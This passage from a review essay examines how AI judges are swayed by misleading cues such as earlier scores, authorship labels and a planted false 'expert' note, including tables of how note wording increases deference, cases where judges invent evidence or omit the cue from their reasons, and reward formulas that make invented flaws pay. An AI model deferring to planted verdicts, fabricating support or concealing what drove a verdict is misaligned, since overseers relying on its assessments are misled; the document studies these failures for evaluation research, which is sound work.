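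The study's evidence about rationales is weaker still. To measure how far an explanation drifted when the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists by cosine similarity. This runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). Their formula is:

drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

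They report a drift of about 0.75 to 0.81 for every judge. That implies a similarity of −0.50 to −0.62, so the two explanations would have to point in nearly opposite directions. This is hardly believable for two short paragraphs about the same summaries with the same verdict. If the researchers forgot to divide by two when calculating drift, the similarity would be about 0.19 to 0.25, which is possible but still low. In other experiments in the same paper, the drift for direct verdicts is only 0.13 to 0.18. The labels may well have changed the explanations, but it is unclear by how much.

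Tapwal and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only summaries and report no confidence intervals or results from repeated runs with different random seeds. The large swings in the table are unlikely to be due to chance, but small differences between judges could be.

### Locking the evidence before the verdict

The last column of the table shows the effect of a method that Tapwal and colleagues call Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note, and may not yet state a preference. A rule called an *evidence lock* requires the judge to finish these notes before reaching a verdict and forbids changing them afterwards. Using only the notes, the judge then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion and adds up the scores to reach a verdict. It justifies the verdict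 in one sentence that refers back to the notes.

With the lock, the judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts after the reveal, compared with 76% to 85% without it. This is the study's most encouraging result, but ties explain much of it. Under the lock, the judges answered "tie" in 82% to 94% of cases, with or without labels, and a judge that nearly always answers "tie" will rarely change its verdict. "Tie" was usually correct, so the lock did improve the verdicts. It is unclear whether a locked judge would still spot the better summary when there is one, because the researchers do not break down their results for unequal summaries by method.

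The labels can also bias the notes despite the lock, because the judge sees them beside the summaries while it writes. Any biased note is then locked in with the rest. Sequential unmasking, a forensic procedure, protects both the notes and the verdict by withholding the extra information until the examiner has recorded the findings.

Singh found that locking made two stronger judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 (both now dated), perform worse. The judges compared 1,500 pairs of answers for which human preferences were known. In the locked version, one call to the model recorded the evidence, and a second call chose the winner from that record without seeing the answers. Agreement with the human preferences was 4.3 percentage points lower for Claude and 5.6 lower for GPT-5 than with a single call that also asked for explicit evidence. The locked judges also changed their verdicts more often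 when the two answers swapped places.

The single call did about as well as ordinary judging, so asking for evidence did no harm. The two-call version probably did worse because the second call could not go back to the answers when the record had left something out. Singh recommends keeping the record and letting the final judge see the original material too, which seems sensible. However, the experiment had no misleading cue, so it cannot show whether the benefit of blocking one would outweigh the harm the lock did to judging.

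Locking also did not clearly reduce unsupported claims. Another model found them in 2.0% of Claude's ordinary explanations and 1.9% of the locked ones. A lock stops a judge from revising its observations to fit the verdict, but it doesn't make the observations true, so someone still has to check the quotations against the text.

### An earlier score or label

Authorship labels are somewhat artificial, but many working systems show a judge an earlier verdict. If a judge rejects a draft and the writer revises it, the prompt for the new draft may still include the old score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues tested the effect of earlier verdicts in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), using eight judges and 20 fixed texts, which included summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Each judge scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

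In the first condition, the prompt contained only the text and the marking criteria. In the second, it also stated that the text was a revision. In the third, it also included an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark. They ran every combination 100 times at each of four randomness settings, for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations, of which 185,271 were usable. The table compares the third condition with the first.

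| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in share passing, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
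| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included a low previous score, although the effect was tiny for two of them. The cue affected Claude 4.5 Sonnet most and Llama-3.1-8B hardly at all, so the strongest models weren't the most resistant to it. The study made 192,000 calls but used only 20 texts, so its intervals treat the texts, rather than the calls, as the sample. All eight models are older than the best models of December 2026.

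The prompt presented the previous score as a genuine earlier evaluation, so a judge might reasonably give it some weight, though a 1.0 should cause more concern than a 3.9. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave the text a 5 about 93% of the time without a previous score, and almost always a 4 with one, whatever that score was. On a summarisation task it did respond to the number, raising its own score by about 0.27 for each extra point. Even where deferring to an earlier score is reasonable, it defeats the purpose of asking for a second evaluation.

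The more worrying results come from real data. Kapetanovic and colleagues at Infobip, a messaging company, took 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. People had already put each message into one of three categories. An older model, Llama-3-8B, had classified about half of the messages correctly, and the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to judge them again.

The older model had misclassified 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when given no previous label, but only 11.3% when shown the older model's wrong label. When told only that this was a re-evaluation, it corrected 23.0%, about the same as with no label, so the drop came with the label and the attempt details. For the 219 messages that the older model had classified correctly, the researchers deliberately supplied a wrong label. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without a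 label, and it changed 17 of the 167 to the wrong label. A change from a correct verdict to a wrong one when a cue is added is a *harmful flip*, and the reverse is a *helpful flip*.

A second judge that sees the first judge's answer is therefore a weak safeguard. Its purpose is to correct the first judge's errors, and in this system seeing the label cut the number it corrected roughly in half.

### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

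Kapetanovic and colleagues tried to reduce the cue's effect on GPT-4.1 by telling it to ignore the cue or making it reason carefully before judging. The results depended on the task.

On one summary, the extra information lowered the average score by 0.43. With an explicit warning to disregard previous scores and attempt numbers, the drop was 0.46. The warning stopped GPT-4.1 from responding to the size of the previous score, but the presence of any previous score still lowered the one it gave. Step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63.

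The warning worked much better on the marketing messages. Accuracy on the 219 messages was 74.4% with or without the wrong label, and GPT-4.1 adopted the label in only 7 of the 163 cases it judged correctly without it. The interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −5 to +5 percentage points, so a modest effect is still possible. Even with the warning, GPT-4.1 corrected fewer of the older model's mistakes when it saw the label (22.5%) than when it didn't (29.7%).

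Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects on the same data. It raised the share of errors that GPT-4.1 corrected from 21.6% to 36.9% without a label, and from 11.3% to 22.5% with the wrong label. But even without a label, it lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.0% on messages the older model had classified correctly. GPT-4.1 seems simply to have disagreed with the older model more often, which helps only when the older model is wrong. With step-by-step reasoning, adding the wrong label changed 20 of 149 correct verdicts to that label, a rate no better than under the ordinary prompt.

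Tapwal and colleagues' small judges also did badly when they had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, without locking their notes. They recognised most ties this way when there were no labels. But when the true labels were shown, their choices shifted 55 to 71 percentage points towards summary 1, compared with 29 to 49 points when they gave direct verdicts. A list of criteria may give a judge more opportunities to express a preference it already has.

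Padding one summary with redundant text had a similar effect. The judges' explanations matched the cue, for instance by treating length as detail, in 48% to 70% of cases when they worked through the criteria, 30% to 55% when they gave direct verdicts, and 15% to 26% with the evidence lock. Padding changes the text itself, so this isn't a pure test of a cue, but the added words carried no new information.

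Where possible, removing the cue is better than either remedy, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend it. But some cues are hard to recognise. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether a judge's earlier verdicts influence its next one when many items share a conversation, as they often do to save money. The 12 judges ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, all since overtaken by newer models. A run of mostly "no" or mostly "yes" answers shifted the next verdict towards the same answer by about 5 percentage points on average. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty, and the effect was about twice as large for items on which the judge was already unsure. Temkit suggests starting a new conversation for every item.

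A filename can change the score that a current model gives a text. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. Each document's text stayed the same, but the filename in the prompt was either neutral or attributed the document to Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Compared with neutral or human labels, AI labels lowered the average score by 0.09 with GPT-6.1 Sol and by 0.20 with Gemini 4 Argon, and raised it by 0.12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

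Those averages are small, but the filename shifted scores for individual documents by larger amounts, in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 5.5's average score for one document differed by 0.85 between two filenames, nearly half the gap between the documents it scored highest and lowest. Correcting for the average bias would leave most of that error in place. The sample was only four documents, all by Popov, so Popov had the same models score another 90 texts written by language models. The filename's effect on even these newest judges again varied significantly from text to text.

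### How rarely judges mention the cue

A biased judge would do less harm if its explanation mentioned what had influenced it, because a reader could then discount the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges' explanations do this. They added a sentence about the supposed author or date to each text in 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories, then swapped the sentences within each pair. The judges chose the better text and gave a brief reason.

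The table gives results for the stories. The shift is how many percentage points more often a judge chose the first story when it had the favoured label than when the second story had it. The favoured labels were "written recently (in 2025)" rather than in 1950, and an educated author rather than an uneducated one.

| Judge | Shift towards "recent" | Reasons mentioning the date | Shift towards "educated" | Reasons mentioning education |
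|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

All six judges are now outdated models. Claude 3 Haiku's choice depended heavily on the supposed date of the story, yet its stated reasons never mentioned the date. Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had little consistent effect on any judge. With 100 pairs per condition, differences of a few points could be noise, but a 71-point shift is too large to be.

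The judges were somewhat more open when they judged factual answers, where Qwen3-235B mentioned education in 76% of its reasons and Gemma-3-27B in 58%. A date is arguably relevant to a factual question, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. Preferring the newer answer therefore isn't always a mistake, though that preference is harder to defend for a story the judge has just read.

Mentioning a cue was a poor sign of having followed it. On the factual questions, Qwen3-235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, but swapping the labels moved its choices by only 3 points. Searching the reasons for suspicious words would have wrongly flagged Qwen3-235B for ethnicity and wrongly cleared Claude 3 Haiku on dates. The only reliable way to detect a cue's influence is to run the judge again with a different cue.

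The judge's explanation omits the cue partly because the prompt asked for a brief one, and one or two sentences can't cover everything. But longer reasoning may also leave it out. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) searched 4,560 reasoning traces from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an older model. They found no mention of a sentence about the verdict's consequences, even though that sentence had made the model more lenient.

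### Changed reasons and invented evidence

A rationale that omits what actually influenced the verdict is unfaithful but not necessarily fabricated, so most of these experiments provide little evidence on whether judges invent evidence. Kapetanovic et al., Temkit and Popov analysed only scores and verdicts. Marioriyad et al. and Gupta et al. also checked whether the judge mentioned the cue, but not whether its other reasons were true.

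Tapwal and colleagues measured how the wording of explanations changed, although their title uses the word "fabricated". They do not report whether the passages their judges quoted appeared in the texts. Singh counted unsupported claims, but used another model to check them and did not include a misleading cue.

The experiment closest to this question is in *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025). It used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, and AI-written versions in the same styles. Fourteen models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1, judged which passage better fitted a style and then explained their choice. They did this once with the human and AI passages labelled correctly and once with the labels swapped.

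Reversing the labels changed the choice in 1,899 of 5,846 comparisons (32.5%). In 96% of these cases, at least one standard that had counted in favour of one passage now counted in favour of the other. When the choice stayed the same, this happened only about 1% of the time. One would expect this pattern from a model justifying a choice it has already written down. The 1% figure fits poorly with the large drift that Tapwal and colleagues report for unchanged verdicts, although the two measures are different.

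Most of the reversed reasons were matters of opinion. One passage imitated a Cockney accent through heavy phonetic spelling. When the passage was correctly labeled as human, Claude 3.5 Haiku praised its "deep commitment to representing the Cockney accent". When the labels were reversed, Claude Sonnet 4 called it "nearly incomprehensible". Both comments describe a real feature of the passage, and a reader could reasonably agree with either.

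One exercise banned the letter "e", a rule that anyone can check. The human version followed the rule, while GPT-4's version broke it nine times. The judges chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs when it was correctly labeled and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human. GPT-4o mini justified this choice with fabricated evidence, claiming that the text succeeded in "effectively omitting the letter 'e' throughout the narrative".

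Whether the label caused the fabrication is less clear. Language models process text in chunks of several letters and are known to be bad at spelling tasks, so GPT-4o mini might have made the same false claim with no label at all. The label may only have changed which passage the claim was used to support. Separating these explanations would require counting the false claims about the letter "e" under each label. Haverals and Martin recorded which passage each reason favoured, but not whether the reason was true.

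## Experiments with judges that can gather their own evidence

When GPT-4o mini claimed that the letter "e" never appeared in the passage, it could only read the text. A judge able to run a short script could have counted the letter. If judges made such errors only because they couldn't check their claims, agentic judges should largely avoid them.

Tools make judges more accurate when nobody is misleading them. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether AI agents had completed tasks such as researching a question on the web, reorganising files or editing a spreadsheet. They scored the judges by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, on a scale of 0 to 100. With tools, GPT-5 mini rose from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64 to 77, though both are older models.

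Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, found a larger gap with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also has successors by now. They tested judges on 2,586 requirements, drawn from 100 personal-assistant tasks, that people had marked as met or unmet. A judge that read only the agent's answer had an F1 of 0.65 out of 1. Two agentic judges that could inspect the resulting files and data scored 0.92 and 0.96, and the better one was the researchers' own system. An earlier agentic judge scored only 0.52, although it had access to the same kinds of records as the best one. Access to evidence seems to help only if the judge looks in the right places and draws the right conclusion.

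### A false note from an expert

Brown and colleagues, whose study supplied the examples of failure in the first section, planted a misleading cue, which neither of the two studies above did. Their judges (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B) assessed the finished work of AI agents from five datasets. Three came from AJ-Bench and covered file organisation, databases and web research. The other two were Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs). Each judge could read the full record of the agent's actions and use tools to check the result.

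Each judge assessed about 980 pieces of work, each three times without a cue and three times with one. The cue was a note in the judge's standing instructions stating that a senior domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a confident verdict. That verdict was always the opposite of the one the judge had reached without the cue, so it was wrong whenever the judge had been right.

Shi and colleagues relied mostly on automatic checks, such as software tests and queries to the finished database, to tell which verdicts were right. They describe the checks on task success as deterministic, but this isn't true of the web research, where human annotators wrote and applied a scoring rubric.

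| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned, average of five datasets | Range across datasets | Accuracy counting only harmful flips | Accuracy counting all flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 40% | 36–48% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 17% | 3–27% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 38% | 12–77% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 27% | 6–48% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

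Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate when every note was false. The judges' accuracy differed by only six points without the note, so the differences between them when the notes were false came mainly from how readily they deferred to the notes. The most extreme figure, 77% for Qwen3-235B on databases, is based on only 47 correct verdicts.

Sonnet 4.6 appeared much steadier. The note overturned only 3% of its correct verdicts on SWE-Bench Verified and corrected none of its 37 wrong verdicts on Terminal-Bench 2.0. But the researchers had also used Sonnet 4.6 as the agent for both datasets, so it was judging its own work, and both results might partly reflect a preference for its own output.

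The last column also gives credit for wrong verdicts that the note corrected. The test is harsher than leaving an ordinary mistaken or outdated verdict in the prompt, which is how Brown and colleagues treat it. The judges were right about three-quarters of the time and the note always contradicted them, so the note was right only about a quarter of the time. A competent reviewer would be right more often. Opus 4.7 had 287 harmful flips and 150 helpful ones, which implies that notes correct more than about two-thirds of the time would have raised its accuracy, if the reviewer's mistakes were unrelated to the judge's. For Sonnet 4.6, the break-even point is about half. The experiment shows that judges give too much weight to a confident note when it is false, not that outside opinions always make them less accurate.

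### Two hundred correct rows and a failing verdict

The database migration from the first section, in which an agent copied 200 customer records, is the clearest case of a judge that had all the facts. Without the note, the judge counted the new rows and checked their identification numbers, which correctly ran from 60 to 259. It confirmed that the fax field was empty in every row and that every customer had the right support representative. It then compared some records with the originals and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99.

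With the note, the judge made the same kinds of check and got the same results. It called the database evidence "clear" and then tried to reconcile it with the expert's claim. It ran three more checks, including another count, and these also supported the agent. But it failed the agent's work, with a confidence of 0.7. It listed both the successful database checks and the expert's verdict as evidence, and acknowledged that they conflicted.

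The judge made the mistake of treating the expert's conclusion as evidence and giving it more weight than the rows. Agents can do the same when someone blames them for a fault. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that false accusations led the worst of them to damage correct work in 60% of runs. Unlike the judge, though, those models could not get the decisive facts.

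### Sorting the harmful flips

Brown and colleagues wanted to know how often judges failed in this way and how often they invented evidence. They gave a panel of three models (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick) the judge's run with the note and its run without it, together with the task, the note and the correct outcome. Each model assigned the flip to one of three categories:

- **Over-trust:** the judge reached the right conclusion from its own evidence, then changed its verdict to match the note.
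- **Hallucination:** the judge stated something that its own observations did not support, or added a requirement that the task never set. This is fabricated evidence in the sense used here.
- **Under-investigation:** the judge skipped or weakened a decisive check that it had made without the note. The number of tool calls did not matter.

The panel decided by majority vote, with Opus 4.7 breaking ties. It classified each flipped run separately, from a pool of 197 pieces of agents' work. It also covered graded questions, such as how robust a software repair was, where a shift of at least 10 points out of 100 counted as a flip. These questions have no answer key, so such a shift is not necessarily an error.

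Over-trust made up 67% to 75% of harmful flips for the two Claude judges. Under-investigation accounted for 11% of their flips combined, which leaves 14% to 22% for fabrication. The two open-weight judges, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, fabricated evidence or under-investigated more often. (An appendix lists Opus 4.6 among the judges in this analysis, almost certainly a mistake for Opus 4.7.) With only two judges in each group, the difference could come from capability or from how each company trains its models.

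The causes of flips also varied with the kind of question. On pass-or-fail verdicts about task success, the panel attributed 33% of flips to fabrication and 46% to over-trust. On the most open-ended questions, it attributed only 11% to 19% to fabrication and 67% to 68% to over-trust. Brown and colleagues suggest that a judge facing a hard fact has to invent something to agree with the note, whereas on a matter of opinion it can just lower the score. This explanation is plausible, but the 33% figure is too high.

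Three people independently classified 97 of the harmful flips on task success without seeing the panel's answers. By majority, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to fabrication. The panel reported fabrication in 26 of the 97 cases. The people agreed in eight of these, which were nearly all the fabrications they identified, and disagreed in the other 18. If the panel overreported fabrication at the same rate across all the pass-or-fail verdicts, the true share would be about 11%. Nobody checked the open-ended questions by hand, so the apparent contrast between the two kinds of question may be partly or wholly due to the panel's errors.

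The human check supports the main result, since people found over-trust at least as dominant as the panel did. It also shows that a vote among models can be worse than its best member. Opus 4.7 alone matched the human majority in 77% of cases, the panel in 74%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 34%, which is about the rate expected from guessing. However, Opus 4.7 was also one of the judges, so the failures it classified included its own. The paper reports that the panel recognised 53 of 59 over-trust cases, but 73% of 97 is 71, not 59, so the panel probably recognised about three-quarters of them rather than nine-tenths.

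Over-trust is a broad category too. One task was to find five East Asian stringed instruments from the nineteenth century on display at the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The agent called one of them a huqin, while the museum's record calls it an erhu. The judge found that the erhu belongs to the huqin family and passed the answer. With the note, it found the same fact but failed the answer as a factual error. The judge weighed a borderline point differently, and one of the three runs without the note had also failed the answer. This case counts as over-trust even though it has little in common with the one where the judge failed a migration after counting all 200 rows.

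### How the invented reasons took shape

The fabrications were rare, but they show how a judge got from the note to a false claim. In the backup-folder case from the first section, the judge listed the expert's verdict as evidence "suggesting" that a hidden test looked in some other folder. It had not observed such a test. It had accepted the note and worked out what would have to be true for correct work to fail. The judge then failed the work with a confidence of 0.82.

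In the editing macros case, the judge first confirmed that the agent's output matched the expected file exactly. It then wrote that the earlier reviewer had "likely flagged" two of the macros as trivial. By the final report, this guess had become a failed requirement that the macros be meaningful, and the completeness score had fallen from 100 to 88. Someone who read only the final report would see a specific criticism of two real macros, and would have to reread the task to discover that it had no such requirement.

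### What makes a note persuasive

In a separate experiment on Sonnet 4.6, Brown and colleagues varied the note's wording. The judge examined failed work and marked each of seven or nine types of error as present or absent. The note attributed every type to the work. They measured its effect as the share of the remaining types that it led the judge to add:

effect = (types marked with the note − types marked without it) / (all types − types marked without it)

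If a judge marks two of seven error types without the note and five with it, the effect is 3/5, or 60%. Some of the added errors may have been present, so this measures the note's influence on the judge rather than the judge's mistakes.

| What varied | Version of the note | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | States that the errors are present | 65.2% |
| | Reports that an expert flagged them and asks for a check | 21.6% |
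| Source | Domain expert | 79.8% |
| | No source named | 61.9% |
| | Automated checker | 53.5% |
| | Earlier AI judge | 38.1% |
| Confidence | "definitely" | 62.4% |
| | "likely" | 40.9% |
| | "possibly" | 21.9% |
| Position | Judge's standing instructions | 77.2% |
| | End of the user's message | 65.6% |
| | One message within the agent's record | 43.2% |

Asking the judge to verify a claim had about a third as much effect as asserting it. The source mattered less than one might hope, because even an unattributed claim had a large effect. An earlier AI judge carried the least authority, but its verdict is the kind an automated system is most likely to pass along, as in the marketing-message system that Kapetanovic and colleagues studied.

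On four of the five datasets, a note claiming failure overturned correct verdicts more often than one claiming success, so judges were more easily misled into rejecting good work than into approving bad work. The rates were 53% for notes claiming failure and 14% for notes claiming success in web research, and 61% and 34% for databases. SWE-Bench Verified showed the reverse, with 21% for notes claiming failure and 36% for notes claiming success. One possible reason for the usual pattern is that a judge can find something to criticise in almost any work, whereas approving a failure means explaining away a specific fault.

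A confident expert verdict in the judge's standing instructions is a very overt cue, so Brown and colleagues also tried a hedged remark from someone who had "only skimmed this quickly" but thought the agent might not have finished. The remark overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the confident note. Some of that 11% may be ordinary variation, since the judges sometimes reach a different verdict even when nothing has changed. Brown and colleagues didn't test subtler hints, such as a filename or a rubric worded as if failure were expected.

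### More effort did not always help

In runs where they took more turns to investigate, the Claude judges overturned more of their correct verdicts and the open-weight judges overturned fewer. This fits how the flips were classified. A longer search helps a judge that would otherwise stop too early, but it doesn't help one that already has the answer and defers to the expert.

Investigating did not necessarily make the Claude judges worse. The researchers did not set the number of turns, and difficult tasks probably take more turns and are easier to misjudge. The conflict with the note may also have created the extra work. In the migration case, the judge made its last three checks because the expert's claim contradicted what it had found.

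Another experiment, with newer models, suggests that the source of the error depends heavily on the model. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small collections of documents about fictional people and events and asked ten models to answer questions by searching them. In some runs the user suggested a wrong answer and added, "but I'm not sure — can you check?" This had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 44 and 42 percentage points of accuracy, mostly because their searches stopped finding the documents that contradicted the user. Qwen3-Next lost 34 points, and often found those documents but did not open them. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 lost 15 to 22 points, mainly by giving wrong answers after opening those documents. Missing responses ruled out a comparison for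 the tenth model, Claude Fable 5. Newer models have since surpassed all ten, some only recently.

Sonnet 4.6 resisted the user's guess but did not resist the expert in Brown and colleagues' study. The cue probably explains the difference, because an unsure user who asks for a check combines two of the weakest versions of the cue in the table above. For the GPT-5.6 models, part of the loss may come from the search tool, which worked by matching words. A model that included the suggested name in its query would mostly have got back documents about that name, whether or not it believed the user.

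Searching can also introduce bias. When Xiao and Yu put a document supporting the wrong answer at the top of the search results, nine of the ten models became more likely to adopt that answer, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the models instead received the relevant documents in full at the start, the order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the searching models had only three tool calls to search and read. But many real judges face similar limits, and they depend on whatever their first search returns.

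### Warnings, checklists and a second pass

Brown and colleagues tested four ways of protecting Sonnet 4.6 from the note.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to any earlier verdict | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist requiring a specific observation for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Page of advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
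| Second pass that overturns a "fail" if it cites no specific observed failure | 16% | 29% |

The checklist did little to prevent harmful flips, as one would expect when the judge already has the observations. The second pass also did little, perhaps because it had no tools. It could check whether the judge had cited a specific failure but not whether that failure existed, so an invented failure could pass the check.

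The one-line warning worked best and cost nothing. Brown and colleagues object that it reduced the rate of helpful flips by 18 percentage points and the rate of harmful flips by only 13. But a judge like Sonnet 4.6 has about three correct verdicts for every wrong one. Out of 100 verdicts, the note would change about 13 from correct to wrong and about 8 from wrong to correct without the warning, compared with about 4 and 3 with it. The warning is clearly worthwhile when the note always contradicts the judge. The lost corrections would matter more if the note came from a reliable reviewer.

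Only some of those corrections are worth protecting. In a second classification, the panel attributed 33% of helpful flips to better investigation, 38% to a new reading of the same evidence, and 29% to deference that happened to be right. One case of better investigation concerned a claim that the director Ari Aster had chosen *Fanny and Alexander* for a published list of favourite films. The website blocked the judge. Without a note, the judge assumed that the claim was plausible and passed the work. With a note that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the list, saw that the film was missing, and correctly failed the work.

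Brown and colleagues conclude that judges should learn to weigh an outside verdict against their own evidence rather than work without one. Their wording experiment suggests a simpler approach, which they didn't test as a remedy. Developers could give the judge only the reviewer's specific doubt to check, or withhold the verdict until the judge has recorded its findings. Asking the judge to look for an archived copy of the list would have prompted the same search.

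The warning may also be less effective outside the experiment, because its writers knew what kind of note the judge would receive. The same applies to the page of advice. An appendix describes it as blind to the attack, but it includes an instruction to disregard any claim that an "expert already reviewed this", which is almost exactly the claim in the note.

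## Evidence on why models invent support for a verdict

The false note in Brown and colleagues' study is enough to explain why a judge marked a correct database migration as failed, because the judge openly deferred to the expert. The note doesn't fully explain why the judge in the backup-folder case made up a reason for the suggested verdict, writing about a hidden test it had never seen.

There are four main possible causes of invented support. Training may have rewarded the model for right verdicts and ignored its reasons. The model may settle on a verdict early and then write reasons to suit it. It may defer to an answer that somebody suggested. Or it may hold a firm but outdated belief and treat anything that contradicts it as false. Several of these causes can operate in one case, because the last two mostly explain how a verdict goes wrong, while the first two help explain the invented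 reasons.

### Training that rewards only the verdict

Developers often improve a verifier through reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a formula assigns each one a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. If the reward doesn't depend on some part of the answer, training doesn't directly shape that part.

DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that newer systems have since overtaken, is the clearest worked example. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier then read each proof, summarised any issues it found and gave its own score. Its reward was:

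R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

Here s′ is the verifier's score and s is the experts' score. R_format is 1 if the response contains certain fixed phrases and a score in the right place, and 0 otherwise. The issues themselves do not affect the reward.

Suppose the experts gave a proof 0 because its fourth step divides by zero. The table shows what four possible responses would earn. The last two columns show a remedy that Shao and colleagues added later, with plausible quality marks filled in for illustration.

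| Verifier's response | Reward for the score alone | Quality of the analysis | Reward with quality included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the division by zero, scores 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names an imaginary flaw in step 2, scores 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names the division by zero but calls it minor, scores 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Finds no flaw, scores 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the original formula, a verifier that cites an imaginary flaw in a flawed proof can earn full marks, twice what it would earn for finding the real flaw but misjudging how serious it is. If the proof is sound, an imaginary flaw that lowers the score also lowers the reward.

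The formula gives no more reward for an invented flaw than for a real one, so a verifier that can find the real flaw loses nothing by naming it. The incentive to invent a flaw arises when the verifier can't find one. Suppose every proof deserves either 0 or 1, and the verifier has learned that 80% of proofs for problems like this one are flawed. It reads the proof and finds nothing wrong. Passing the proof earns an average reward of 0.2, and failing it earns 0.8. A score of 0.5 would earn 0.5, and in any case it means "minor errors" rather than "I'm not sure". Failing the proof therefore gives the highest expected reward, and to justify a score of 0, the verifier's analysis has to name a flaw.

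Shao and colleagues' remedy was meta-verification. Experts graded the verifier's analyses at 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the issues existed and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those grades, and its prediction became a third factor in the reward:

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

An imaginary flaw now earns nothing, provided the meta-verifier recognises it. Let q be the chance that it doesn't. In the example above, failing the proof with an invented flaw earns 0.8q on average, while passing it still earns 0.2, so inventing a flaw pays whenever q is above 0.25. If p is the share of proofs that are flawed, and p is above one half, inventing pays when

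q > (1 − p) / p

If nine proofs in ten are flawed, the meta-verifier has to catch about eight in nine invented flaws to remove the incentive to invent them. The remedy therefore depends on the mix of proofs in training as well as on the quality of the meta-verifier. A side effect is that a verifier that can't find the flaw then scores best by passing the proof, which is an honest report of what it found but usually the wrong verdict.

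On a validation set, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But training had rewarded the verifier for earning high grades from the meta-verifier, so some of the improvement may come from the verifier learning to write analyses whose flaws the meta-verifier misses. New grades from the mathematicians would have been much better evidence.

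The figures aren't rates of fabrication either. An average of 0.85 could mean that 15% of the analyses were worthless or that 30% were half right, and an analysis can lose marks for exaggerating a real flaw. Still, the starting figure suggests that a verifier rewarded only for its scores did not invent flaws most of the time, even though it could have done so without losing reward.

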